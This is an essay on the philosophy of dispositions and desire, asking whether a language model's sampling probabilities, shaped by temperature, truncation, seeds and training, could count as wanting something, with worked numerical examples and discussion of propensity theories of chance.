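# Sampling Probabilities and Desire in Language Models

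## How models sample text and how desire can be a disposition

A large language model, the kind of program behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, builds a reply piece by piece. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a second routine, the sampler, picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. The same model may therefore give different answers to the same question. Many philosophers hold that to want something is to have a disposition, roughly a readiness to act so as to bring that thing about. If they are right, a model's probability of producing certain words at least looks like something that might make up a desire.

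Suppose an experimenter asks a model a thousand times, each time in a new conversation, whether it would rather write a limerick or proofread a contract. The model names the limerick, which is listed first, in 70% of runs and the contract in the other 30%. What, if anything, does the model want?

The model may want to write the limerick, and the other 300 answers may be slips. It may want both, but the limerick more. It may have a passing whim in each conversation, with the whims happening to split seven to three. Or it may want nothing, and the 70% may reflect no more desire than a loaded die's tendency to land on six. More runs would make the figure more precise but would not decide between these four readings. A thousand runs already fix it to within about three percentage points, and ten thousand would fix it to within one.

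### From prompt to answer

A program first cuts the prompt, the text that the model receives, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The trained network takes in the whole sequence and computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, which can run to 100,000 entries. Logits can be negative and need not sum to one, so a further calculation turns them into probabilities. The sampler draws a token according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the end of the text, and the network computes new logits for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer or the text reaches a length limit.

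The experimenter counts whole answers, so the probabilities that the network computes for tokens have to be combined. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The probability of choosing the limerick is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that the experimenter would count as choosing it. Suppose the model opens with the word "Task" in 80% of runs and chooses the limerick in three quarters of those. In the other 20% it opens with "I" and chooses the limerick in half. The probability of choosing the limerick is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, even though no single step had a 70% probability.

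Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, so chance can affect the result before the answer begins. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users of that model cannot turn the reasoning off and can control only its depth, through a setting called effort. With such a model, the 70% could arise in two ways. The reasoning might be much the same every time and leave the answer to a 70/30 draw, or it might favor the limerick in 700 runs and the contract in 300, with the answer then following almost certainly. Both would produce the same tally, and an outside experimenter may have trouble telling them apart because Anthropic's interface omits the text of the reasoning by default.

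### Temperature, truncation and the seed

The step from logits to probabilities uses a formula called the softmax, which Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, give in its usual form:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is the probability that the sampler draws it, and the denominator sums over every token j in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can choose. The name comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution uses the same form of equation to give the probability that a system is in a particular state, based on that state's energy.

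In the simplest version of the opening case, the model answers with one word and only two words have any real chance. If the logit for "limerick" exceeds the logit for "contract" by 0.85, then at T = 1 the odds in favour of "limerick" are exp(0.85), or about 2.34 to 1, which is a probability of 2.34/3.34, or about 70%. The odds depend only on the gap between the logits, divided by the temperature. A T below 1 widens the gap and raises the probability above 70%, while a T above 1 narrows it and lowers the probability towards 50%, but "limerick" remains the more likely word at any temperature.

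As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Software can't divide by zero, so it generally handles a temperature of 0 by skipping the random draw and taking the token with the highest logit at every step. Engineers call this greedy decoding. In the one-word case, it would increase the number of limericks from 700 in a thousand to all thousand.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw and redistributes their probability among the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds p, so the number it keeps varies from step to step. Li and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 in their main experiments, a setting that would keep both words from the opening case. With a top-p of 0.6, the sampler would discard "contract" because the probability of "limerick" alone exceeds 0.6. An experimenter who saw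 only the answers could not tell whether the limericks came from this truncation or from greedy decoding.

The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence with no visible pattern. The seed affects which answer turns up in a given run but not the probabilities. In one of their experiments, Li and colleagues asked each question three times, starting with a seed of 42 and adding 1 for each repeat. The same seed with the same settings should reproduce the same answer, so fixing the seed leaves little or nothing in the run undetermined. It is then puzzling what sort of probability the 70% can be. In practice, the repeat is not always exact. In an older guide to its programming interface, Anthropic warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0. It also described temperature as the "amount of randomness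 injected into the response", which is useful but slightly inaccurate, because the temperature only sets the odds for a random draw that happens anyway.

Users of some current models cannot change these settings. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, as Anthropic told developers when it released Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* include a similar warning for Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out on 7 October 2026. Developers in a forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, quote an OpenAI error message to the effect that only the default temperature of 1 works with the model in question. Such models still have odds of giving each answer, and an outside experimenter can estimate them by counting answers, but only at the settings the company chose. To find out how the 70% would change at other settings, she needs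 a model she can run herself. Li and colleagues tested twelve such models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9.

### Fragile glass

A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would behave under certain conditions. The standard example is a glass's fragility. In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) calls fragility the disposition, shattering its manifestation, and striking the circumstance that brings the manifestation about. A glass can be fragile for a century without ever breaking.

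On one simple definition, an object has the disposition to shatter when struck if and only if it would shatter if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis and collects cases that challenge it. The best known, from the philosophers Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, is a fragile glass in protective packing. The glass would not break if struck, but most people would say it is still fragile. The packing is a mask, meaning that it stops the glass from breaking without removing its disposition to break.

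Masking a disposition differs from removing one. Packing a glass masks its fragility, since the glass will break as easily as ever once unwrapped. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) gives the example of glass-blowers annealing a new joint, which makes it less fragile by changing the glass itself.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the usual verdict on the packed glass. They argue that, while packed, the glass has no disposition to break when struck but does have a disposition to break when struck *without packing*, and that the simple analysis is correct about both. The same choice comes up with the sampler. Under a top-p of 0.6, the model never names the contract. One can describe this as a 30% tendency that truncation masks, or say that a model running with those settings has no such tendency. Which description is better depends partly on whether the disposition belongs to the trained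 network alone or to the network together with its sampler.

Another awkward case is C. B. Martin's wire. The wire is dead, but a device connected to it senses when a conductor is about to touch it and makes it live at that moment. The wire therefore conducts every time it is tested, though it had no disposition to conduct before the test. Questions about preference carry a similar risk. If nothing in the model leans towards limericks until a prompt asks it to choose, then in her thousand runs the experimenter has measured something that her question produced.

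A simpler problem with the "if" definition is that "If asked, the model would name the limerick" is false of 300 runs in 1,000. People ordinarily speak of dispositions as coming in degrees, as when they call one glass more fragile than another. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have objected to conditional analyses because conditionals don't come in degrees. A tendency with a numerical probability seems to need a different analysis, and the usual candidate is a propensity, a physical tendency to produce an outcome with a certain probability.

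### Wanting as a readiness to act

Trying to get something is good evidence of wanting it, but people also want many things they are not trying to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and does not feel like going to the shop. She makes no attempt to get one, but she would if it were less trouble. A dispositional theory identifies her desire with that readiness to act. In the simplest version of the theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about.

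The simplest form fails when people have false beliefs. A hiker wants to reach a lake and believes that the left-hand path leads there, but it leads to a quarry. She is disposed to turn left, which will take her to the quarry, even though she has no wish to see it. Robert Stalnaker's version, in *Inquiry* (1984), adds a clause to deal with this. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes it in full. In plain words, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to make it so *if one's beliefs were true*. If the hiker were right about the path, turning left would get her to the lake, so on this version she wants to reach the lake.

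Stalnaker also defines belief as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. Because he defines belief and desire in terms of each other, a single act isn't enough to show what someone desires. A woman who takes the left-hand path to the quarry may want to go there, or she may want to go to the lake and be wrong about the way. We can tell which only by knowing what else she would do, such as whether she would turn back if someone showed her a map.

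The same goes for the model's answer. Naming a task counts as an act, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take "act" to cover verbal behaviour. It is harder to say what naming the task would tend to bring about, because that depends on what the model believes. If the model in some sense believes that whichever task it names will come next, then naming the limerick fits a desire to write one. If it believes the question is small talk, the same answer might fit a desire to please the person asking. And if it has nothing that deserves to be called belief, Stalnaker's definition cannot be applied. The 70% figure on its own is compatible with all three possibilities.

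Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that some artificial systems have desires on this account, but the systems they have in mind do much more than answer a question. Their main example is a set of simulated townspeople, built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which a program gives a language model a written memory and a daily planning routine. One character's starting description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident of the town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked the replies into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for the desire is the sentence in the memory file that records the goal. That sentence stays the same while the sampler makes thousands of draws, and it shapes what many of them lead to. In the opening case, each run starts from the same blank conversation and ends with a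 word, with no stored goal to shape the draws, so the argument for the party-planner does not carry over to the 70% as it stands.

On another dispositional theory, the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. A system without feelings would therefore have no desires, however it acted. Stalnaker's account requires only dispositions to act. It is also more widely held, and Timothy Schroeder, who argues against accounts of this type, calls them the standard theory of desire.

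A woman who is asleep may still want to finish her novel, since she would go back to it on waking. Philosophers call this a standing desire. When the desire influences what she types the next morning, it is occurrent, meaning active at that moment. A model that nobody is running could have only standing desires, if it has any desires at all.

We therefore need to answer two questions before using the 70% to support any claim about what the model wants. Is a sampling probability, the chance that a model with given settings and a given prompt produces a given output, the right kind of disposition to constitute a desire? If so, what would have to be added to a tendency to say "limerick" before it counted as wanting to write one?

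## What kind of disposition a sampling probability is

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about dice. In 1910, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that a die has a "would-be", a property somewhat like a person's habit (*Notes on the Doctrine of Chances*, collected in Peirce, 1978). If a die's odds are like a habit, then a model's 70% lean towards limericks might be a simple relative of a person's taste for them.

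Peirce was correcting his own earlier definition of a probability as the number of times an event happens divided by the number of occasions for it. If someone threw a die once and then dissolved it in nitric acid, that definition would make its probability of landing on a six either 0 or 1, which is hardly right. The probability has to be the ratio that *would* appear in an endless run of throws, whether or not anyone makes them. Similarly, if the developer deleted the model after a single answer, it would still have been true that the model would name the limerick about 70% of the time. The experimenter's thousand answers are evidence of this tendency, which could exist without them. In *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), Peirce had already added the condition that the ratio holds as long as nothing material changes. For a model, a new temperature, a reworded question or a software update could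 each be a material change.

A sampling probability is only partly like a habit. People acquire habits through repetition, and each repetition tends to strengthen the habit. A die's odds come from its shape and balance, and throwing it doesn't change them until it wears down. A language model is somewhere in between. It acquired its tendencies through training, but the network stays fixed in ordinary use, so naming the limerick in one conversation makes it no likelier in the next. Habits also tend to affect many kinds of behavior. A woman who always reads before bed will pack a book for a trip and look for a lamp in her hotel room. A die's would-be shows itself in only one way, and Peirce thought it much simpler than a person's habit. The 70% is so far more like the die's would-be, because it is a tendency to give one answer to one question.

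### What has the tendency

Karl Popper developed the best-known propensity theory in the 1950s, partly to make sense of probabilities in quantum physics. *On the relation between quantum theory and probability* (2021) traces his reasoning. He had once held that a probability of 1/6 for a three is just the frequency of threes in a practically endless series of throws of a die. He then noticed that the throws have to take place under the same conditions, so he attached the probability to those conditions. In 1959 he wrote that every experimental arrangement "generates physical propensities which can be tested by frequencies." As *Karl Popper's Forgotten Role in the Quantum Debate* (2018) explains, the arrangement includes both the system and its environment, and if the conditions change, so does the distribution.

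On Popper's view, the 70% tendency belongs to the network together with the sampler, its settings and the prompt. In the one-word case, the probability of "limerick" is about 85% at a temperature of 0.5, 70% at 1 and 60% at 2. Each temperature makes a different arrangement, with its own propensity. If a desire were a propensity in Popper's sense, changing the temperature would change what the system wants without changing anything that training produced. That sounds strange, but it may not be absurd, since alcohol changes what people are likely to do, and sometimes what they want, without changing much of what they have learned.

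An example from Donald Gillies, another propensity theorist, suggests a way to avoid this result. It is quoted in Bradley (2017), *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?* A coin biased towards heads would probably show less bias on the Moon, where gravity is weaker, so its probability of heads, like its weight, depends on the surrounding gravity as well as on the coin. Weight also depends on mass, which is the same everywhere, and Bradley asks whether chance depends on some similarly fixed property. It is hard to say for a coin, but in the one-word case the gap between the model's logits is a clear candidate, because it stays at 0.85 whatever the temperature. Someone who thinks a temperature setting can't change what a model wants could say that any desire it has lies in this gap.

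D. H. Mellor's *The Matter of Chance* (1971) offers a theory that fits this idea. In Mellor's view, a tossed coin manifests the chance distribution itself, meaning its odds of landing on each side, rather than a particular result. A fair coin therefore manifests its propensity completely on every toss, however it lands. This removes a difficulty for the opening case. "If asked, the model would name the limerick" is false of 300 runs in a thousand, but "if asked, the model would have 70/30 odds of naming the limerick" may be true of them all.

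Mellor's account fits well with how a network works. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a network computes the same logits every time if the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the input and the numerical conditions are the same. The sampler applies the temperature only afterwards. So the network alone can be said to manifest the same set of logits in all thousand runs.

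But logits aren't chances, because the network can compute them when nothing is being sampled. A researcher can feed it a finished document and read off the probability of each word, and during that process the network has no chance of naming a task. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, says that developers add text production to prediction by selecting randomly among the predicted tokens. On its own, the network has a reliable disposition to compute certain numbers. It has a propensity to name the limerick only in that it *would* have certain odds of doing so if someone ran it with a sampler. We speak of coins in this way when we call a coin biased and treat the toss as the circumstance that brings out the bias. On this reading, the network has many dispositions, one for each temperature, and changing the temperature only changes which of them shows.

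This is not a complete answer for someone who wants to find a desire here, because a desire has to be *for* something. In every run the network manifests a disposition to produce odds covering both tasks, and it does so just as fully when the draw selects the contract.

A defender of the desire reading would have to find the direction in how the odds are distributed, for instance in the limerick's higher probability.

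*Analysis of classical and quantum mechanical concepts of probability* (2024) follows Gillies in dividing propensity theories into two groups. James Fetzer and David Miller hold that a single event can have a propensity, while Gillies and Ian Hacking hold that propensities concern long runs. In Gillies's own theory, a propensity is the tendency of repeatable conditions to produce certain frequencies when they are repeated. On this view, the 70% is a fact about asking this model this question at these settings, and no single conversation has a 70% probability of its own.

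This makes the figure easy to test but does not settle which conditions matter. Suppose the model names the limerick in 70% of runs when the question lists it first and in 40% when the question lists it second. If an experimenter decides the order by tossing a fair coin, the model will name the limerick in 55% of runs. All three figures are long-run propensities, each for its own repeatable conditions, and Gillies's theory gives no reason to treat any one of them as the model's leaning towards limericks.

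*On Individual Risk* (2014) criticizes philosophers for giving little guidance on how to find the value of a propensity except through frequencies. Models have one advantage over dice here, because an experimenter who can run the model herself can calculate the probability of a one-word answer from the logits before sampling any tokens.

We can compute probabilities that have no tendency behind them, however. Paul Humphreys made the general point in *Why Propensities Cannot be Probabilities* (1985). The rules of probability let us reverse a conditional probability, but an effect doesn't bring about its cause. The model that often opens with "Task" chooses the limerick in 70% of runs, and in 60% of runs it opens with "Task" and then chooses the limerick. Given that it chose the limerick, the probability that it opened with "Task" is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. That number is correct, but choosing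 the limerick has no tendency to bring about an opening word that came before it. Rethink Priorities gives another example. A chatbot's network also computes probabilities for the words the user types, though no sampler draws those words. It may give a high probability to the user's next word being "please" while the chatbot has no tendency to put that word in the user's message.

### Whether greedy decoding masks or removes a tendency

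In the one-word case, greedy decoding eliminates the contract answers. On Popper's view it also eliminates the tendency to give them, because the network with a greedy decoder is a new arrangement whose propensity to name the contract is zero. If the tendency belongs to the network alone, greedy decoding looks more like the packing around a glass, which prevents breakage but leaves the glass fragile. The weights and logits are unchanged, and the contract answers return once someone sets the temperature back to 1.

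The tendencies' return under random sampling doesn't show that greedy decoding only masked them, because a tendency that has been removed can also return. Demagnetising a nail removes its tendency to attract iron filings, even though the nail can be magnetised again. A better test is to take away the supposed mask and see what remains. A glass without its packing can still be struck, but a network without any decoder produces no answer. It needs some rule for picking tokens, and greedy decoding is one of several. Calling greedy decoding a mask requires treating random drawing at some temperature as the normal condition and greedy decoding as interference with it.

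For one-word answers, greedy decoding plausibly shows the model's real leaning, and the 300 contract answers come from noise that the sampler adds. For longer answers, greedy decoding can select the option the model is less likely to choose overall. Suppose a model opens with "Task" in 55% of runs and with "I" in 45%. After "Task" it chooses the contract 55% of the time and the limerick 45%. After "I" it always chooses the limerick. Its overall probability of choosing the limerick is 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 1, or about 70%, but a greedy decoder takes "Task" and then the contract every time.

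The same network chooses the limerick in seven runs out of ten at a temperature of 1 but never under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, and the most likely first token can lead away from the most likely answer. In this case, no single logit gap underlies the choice at every temperature, with temperature only scaling its effect. Experimenters who report greedy answers as a model's true preferences are making an assumption they should check, at least for any model that writes more than a word.

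### The case for temperature 1

The best candidate for a normal condition is a temperature of 1. Hydari and Iqbal call the distribution that a model typically has at that setting its "native" one. The reason is pretraining, in which a developer trains the network to predict the next token in a vast body of text. For each token, the training program computes a loss of −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. If "limerick" comes next in 70% of similar passages and "contract" in the other 30%, the average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), where q is now the probability of "limerick". This is lowest when q is 0.7. Since the program normally computes q at a temperature of 1, a well-trained network's probabilities come closest to the frequencies in its training text at that setting.

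A temperature of 1 isn't special in itself. If the developer had divided the logits by 2 throughout pretraining, the network would have learned a gap of about 1.7 instead of 0.85, and a temperature of 2 would give the 70%. The normal temperature is arguably whichever one the developer used in training. People make a similar claim about biological functions when they say that an organ's normal conditions are those for which natural selection shaped it.

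However, pretraining shapes a network to predict what other people wrote. After pretraining alone, the 70% is roughly an estimate of how often people writing this kind of text would choose the limerick. Similarly, a forecaster's 70% chance of rain describes the weather rather than a tendency in the forecaster. Adding a sampler does create a real tendency to output "limerick", but the odds still come from a forecast about other people's words. So even at the setting that pretraining singles out, the 70% has a good explanation that doesn't involve any preference of the model's own.

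After pretraining, developers usually train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or a person scores them, and the training raises the probability of answers that score well. Matching frequencies is no longer the aim. If the contract answer always scored slightly better and nothing else constrained the training, the best policy would be to choose it every time.

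In practice, many developers add a penalty for moving away from the earlier probabilities. In the standard version of this method, the ideal new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the contract answer scores one point more than the limerick answer and β is 0.5. The probability of the contract answer then rises from 30% to about 76%. This new probability depends on both the original forecast and the reward, and an outside experimenter can't work out from the 76% alone how much each contributed.

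Reinforcement learning also changes the argument for a privileged temperature. The relevant temperature might now be the one at which the developer sampled the answers it scored. If that was not 1, pretraining and reinforcement learning would favour different temperatures, and it is hard to see how to choose between them. But reinforcement learning makes Peirce's comparison with habit fit the model better, because it strengthens answers that the model itself has given, according to how well they scored.

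### Seeds, servers and real chance

So far the argument has taken for granted that the sampler's draw is a matter of chance. In most software it isn't, at least in any obvious sense, because the seed fixes the number between 0 and 1 that the sampler uses. If "limerick" has the interval from 0 to 0.7 and "contract" has the rest, then a seed that yields 0.42 always gives "limerick". Hydari and Iqbal express the situation in two formulas, which look like this without their subscripts:

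Y ∼ D(P(· | S))

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

Here S is what the model receives, P its probabilities, D the decoding procedure and Y the output. The first formula treats the output as a random sample. The second adds R, the state of the random number generator, so the inputs fully determine the output. In a demonstration, two separate copies of GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, start from the same seed and each generate 40 tokens. The two texts should match token for token.

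Greedy decoding uses no seed, but on commercial services it often gives different outputs for the same prompt because of rounding. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one scores higher, and all the later text may then differ.

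In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in the order of addition between identical requests to the load on the server (reported in Willison 2025). A service processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The researchers also argued that a popular explanation, that a chip's parallel units finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong.

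Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* reports that in the company's test of a thousand runs at temperature 0, the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens and then split 992 to 8. When the company's engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all thousand runs were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this fix reduced processing speed by about 61.5% in its first version and about 34% after another team improved it. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why developers mostly keep deterministic runs for debugging and verification. Other hardware differences also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied with a standard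 deviation of up to 9%, and the variation almost vanished when the researchers used more precise arithmetic.

The split of 992 to 8 shows the risk of inferring desires from frequencies. On Popper's view, the whole service had a small propensity to produce the minority answer. The near-tie between two tokens was a fact about the network, but the figure of 8 in 1,000 depended on other people's traffic and might have been different on a busier day, so it doesn't measure the strength of a faint wish. The 70% in the one-word case is less sensitive to such conditions, since rounding errors are normally far too small to close a logit gap of 0.85.

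Rounding, server load and the seed are all ordinary physical causes. Many philosophers, including Popper, hold that there is no chance where causes fix the outcome. *Determinism and Chance* (Loewer 2001) quotes Popper: "Objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism." By Popper's standard, a model with a fixed seed has a propensity of 0 or 1 to name the limerick, so the 70% is not a propensity.

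Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, defends the same conclusion by examining the roles that chance must play. One role is to guide belief. Someone who knows that an outcome has a 70% chance should be 70% confident of it, whatever else she knows about the past. But an experimenter who knows the seed and has the program can work out the answer in advance, so it would be unreasonable for her to remain 70% confident. Chance also requires open possibilities, and once the seed is set, only one answer can follow. There may be real chance earlier, because operating systems often build seeds from the timing of hardware events. If some of those events are undetermined, the answer is open until the generator receives its seed, but the chance would lie in the hardware that supplied the seed, not in the network.

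List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, argue that chance can exist at one level of description and be absent at a lower one. They illustrate this with five paths that a number might follow over 25 steps, none of which branches. Rounded to the nearest whole number, the paths are identical up to step 9 and then separate. The same history can therefore continue in several ways at the coarser level, even though each path is fixed at the finer level. For a language model, the coarse description covers the prompt, the settings and the text so far, and the fine description adds the state of the random number generator. Two runs can have the same coarse description but give different answers. List and Pivato consider it a category mistake to object that the seed had already fixed the answer, because the objection uses a fact from one level to correct a probability at another.

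Their argument shows that higher-level chance is coherent, but a seed makes an awkward case for it. Nobody can find out the exact microscopic state of a tossed coin, whereas an experimenter can set the seed by typing "42". The 70% probability exists only if she leaves the seed out of her description of the run, and it is odd for a real feature of the world to depend on that. Glynn (2010) argues in *Deterministic Chance* that sciences above basic physics have their own probabilistic laws even in deterministic worlds, which is a better reason to take such probabilities seriously. The rule that turns logits into probabilities works much like such a law. It predicts how often each word will appear at temperatures nobody has tried, whichever good generator supplies the random numbers.

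A dispositional theory of desire may not depend on how this dispute is resolved. If Schaffer is right, 70% of generator outputs would still lead the model to name the limerick, and that is a fact about how the system would behave under various conditions. Similarly, a glass in a deterministic world is still fragile. If a fixed seed were enough to rule out desires in a model, determinism in the brain would rule them out in people, which few philosophers would accept.

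The source of the difference between the runs matters more. In the one-word case, the network performs the same calculation in all thousand runs, apart from rounding, and only the generator's number varies. The network is therefore no more inclined towards the contract in the 300 runs that name it than in the other 700. This is strong evidence against the idea that each of those 300 conversations contained a passing desire to proofread, at least before the draw. Models that write out their reasoning first are different, because earlier draws may already have inclined the network strongly towards one task by the time it answers.

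## Whether a probability threshold could mark a desire

People call a glass fragile only if it breaks fairly easily. Perhaps a model's tendency to give an answer likewise counts as a desire only if the probability is high enough, so that 70% for the limerick would qualify and 1% for some odd reply would not. Before judging any cut-off, we need to know how the probability changes when someone adjusts settings unrelated to the tasks on offer.

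### How temperature changes the numbers

Suppose a model answers with one of three words, "limerick", "contract" or "recipe", whose logits are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the softmax divides 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the exponentials of the logits, by their sum, 11.11. At a temperature of 0.5 the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and at a temperature of 2 they become 1, 0.5 and 0. After rounding, the probabilities are:

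| Temperature | "limerick" | "contract" | "recipe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Every probability changes with the temperature. With a cut-off of 0.6, the model would want to write a limerick at the two lower temperatures but not at the highest. The probability of a close second option can rise and then fall as the temperature increases. If the logit for "contract" were 1.8 instead of 1, its probability would be 0.397 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.419 at 1 and 0.398 at 2. With a cut-off of 0.4, the model would then want to proofread at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.5 or 2.

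Changing the temperature preserves the order of the words, as it did with two words, and also the ratios between the gaps. In the table, the limerick's lead over the recipe is twice its lead over the contract at every temperature, so its odds against the recipe are always the square of its odds against the contract. At a temperature of 1, its odds are 7.39 to 1 against the recipe and 2.72 to 1 against the contract. At a temperature of 2, they are 2.72 to 1 and 1.65 to 1. An experimenter who counts answers without knowing the temperature can tell that one lead is twice the other, but not how large either lead is.

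Truncation makes the effect of temperature more abrupt, because a change in temperature can make an impossible answer possible. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "limerick" and "contract" together have a probability of 0.91, so the sampler discards "recipe" and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 2, the two words together reach only 0.81, so the sampler keeps "recipe", which has a probability of 0.19. This assumes that the software applies the temperature before truncating, which is the usual order.

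### When the leading answer changes

Changing the temperature can even change which answer a model gives most often. Suppose a user asks a model whether it would like a second proofreading job. At a temperature of 1, the model opens with "Yes" in 40% of runs, "No" in 30% and "Sorry" in 30%. It always accepts after "Yes" and always declines after "No" or "Sorry", so it declines in 60% of runs. At a temperature near 0, it almost always opens with "Yes", the most likely first word, and so accepts.

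Changing the temperature from 1 to T has the same effect as raising each opening word's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Accepting is therefore the likelier answer whenever

0.4^(1/T) > 2 × 0.3^(1/T)

Dividing both sides by 0.3^(1/T) gives (4/3)^(1/T) > 2, which holds when T is below ln(4/3)/ln 2, or about 0.415. At a temperature of 0.2, the model accepts in about 68% of runs.

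In the earlier example where greedy decoding picked the less likely task, the reversal depended on what the model might say after its opening word. Here the opening word alone determines whether the model accepts or declines. The more likely answer changes with temperature only because the model has two common ways to begin a refusal and one way to begin an acceptance. If it began every refusal with "No", at 60%, declining would be more likely at every temperature. It is hard to believe that whether a model wants a job could depend on how many ways English has to decline politely.

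A cut-off on the probability of one exact text would be even less useful. If each token in a 200-token text has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the whole text has a probability of 0.8^200, or about 4 in 10^20. A model could be certain to accept the job and still have almost no chance of doing so in any particular 200-token text, so the cut-off has to apply to groups of answers with the same meaning.

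The experimenter also has to decide how broadly to group the answers. Suppose a model names a limerick in 40% of runs, a sonnet in 30% and a contract in 30%. With a cut-off of 50%, the model counts as wanting to write a poem, which it names in 70% of runs, but not as wanting to write a limerick or a sonnet. That may be right, since a thirsty person can want a drink without wanting any particular drink. But a broader description is always at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and "naming one of the three tasks" has a probability of 100%. If a high probability were enough for a desire, the experimenter could find one in any model by describing its answers broadly enough.

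### Candidate cut-offs

The most generous rule would treat any output with a probability above zero as something the model wants. The softmax gives every token a positive probability because an exponential is always positive, although software can round a tiny enough value down to zero. A token whose logit is 20 below the top one still has a probability of up to about two in a billion. Rounding aside, a model sampled without truncation could therefore produce any string of tokens up to the length limit. By this rule, it would want to give every possible reply, including accepting the job, declining it and writing a page of commas.

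A tendency of this kind may still be a disposition. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, the philosopher Barbara Vetter contrasts "fragile" with "breakable". Steel bridges are breakable, but we don't call them fragile. A single break proves that a thing was breakable but not that it was fragile, since sturdy things sometimes break too. In the same way, one contract answer in a thousand runs proves that the model *can* name the contract. With a cut-off at zero, we can therefore conclude only that a model is able to produce an output, which is a much weaker claim than that it wants to.

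Many dispositions don't require a majority of cases, although a threshold of one half looks more reasonable because people often say that someone tends to do what she does more often than not. In *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) propose that a thing has a disposition to do something in certain circumstances if and only if it would do it in some "suitable proportion" of the specific cases that fit those circumstances. For fragility, the cases might be drops from various heights onto various floors. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* discusses their example of Fred, who has a disposition to become violent in the evening even though he does so on only about a third of evenings.

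The right proportion also depends on which cases one counts, so a cut-off of one half is meaningless unless those cases are specified. Vetter estimates that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but perhaps in less than 1% of all the situations it could be in, since glasses spend most of their time in cupboards. The 70% for the limerick likewise covers only conversations in which someone asks the model to choose. If one conversation in ten thousand contains that question, the model names the limerick in 0.007% of all its conversations.

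An option's probability also depends on how many options there are. In the opening case, with a gap of 0.85 between the logits, the limerick has 70% and the contract 30%. If we add a sonnet whose logit equals the limerick's, the limerick and the sonnet each get 41% and the contract gets 18%. The limerick is now below one half, even though the gap between its logit and the contract's is the same. A real network would compute new logits for the longer question, so the gap might change as well. Likewise, someone who orders pistachio on 30% of her visits to a shop with forty flavors may well want it more than anything else there.

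We could instead require an answer to be more likely than any of its rivals. The pistachio answer would pass this test, and for one-word answers the result is the same at every temperature. But unless there is a tie, every prompt has a most likely answer, even for an untrained network with random weights. The rule would therefore find exactly one desire per question in every system, so it could not identify a system that wants nothing. It also could not identify a system that wants two things, one more than the other, which was one of the earlier readings of the 70%.

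Comparing the probability with a baseline would allow for both possibilities. The simplest baseline is equal chances, so with two tasks any probability above 50% would count. That would include a model that names the limerick in 50.1% of runs. An experimenter could detect this difference with about a million runs, because the standard error would be 0.05 percentage points and the lead of 0.1 points would be two standard errors. More runs can detect even smaller leanings, and at some point a leaning is too slight to be called a "want", however sure the experimenter is that it exists.

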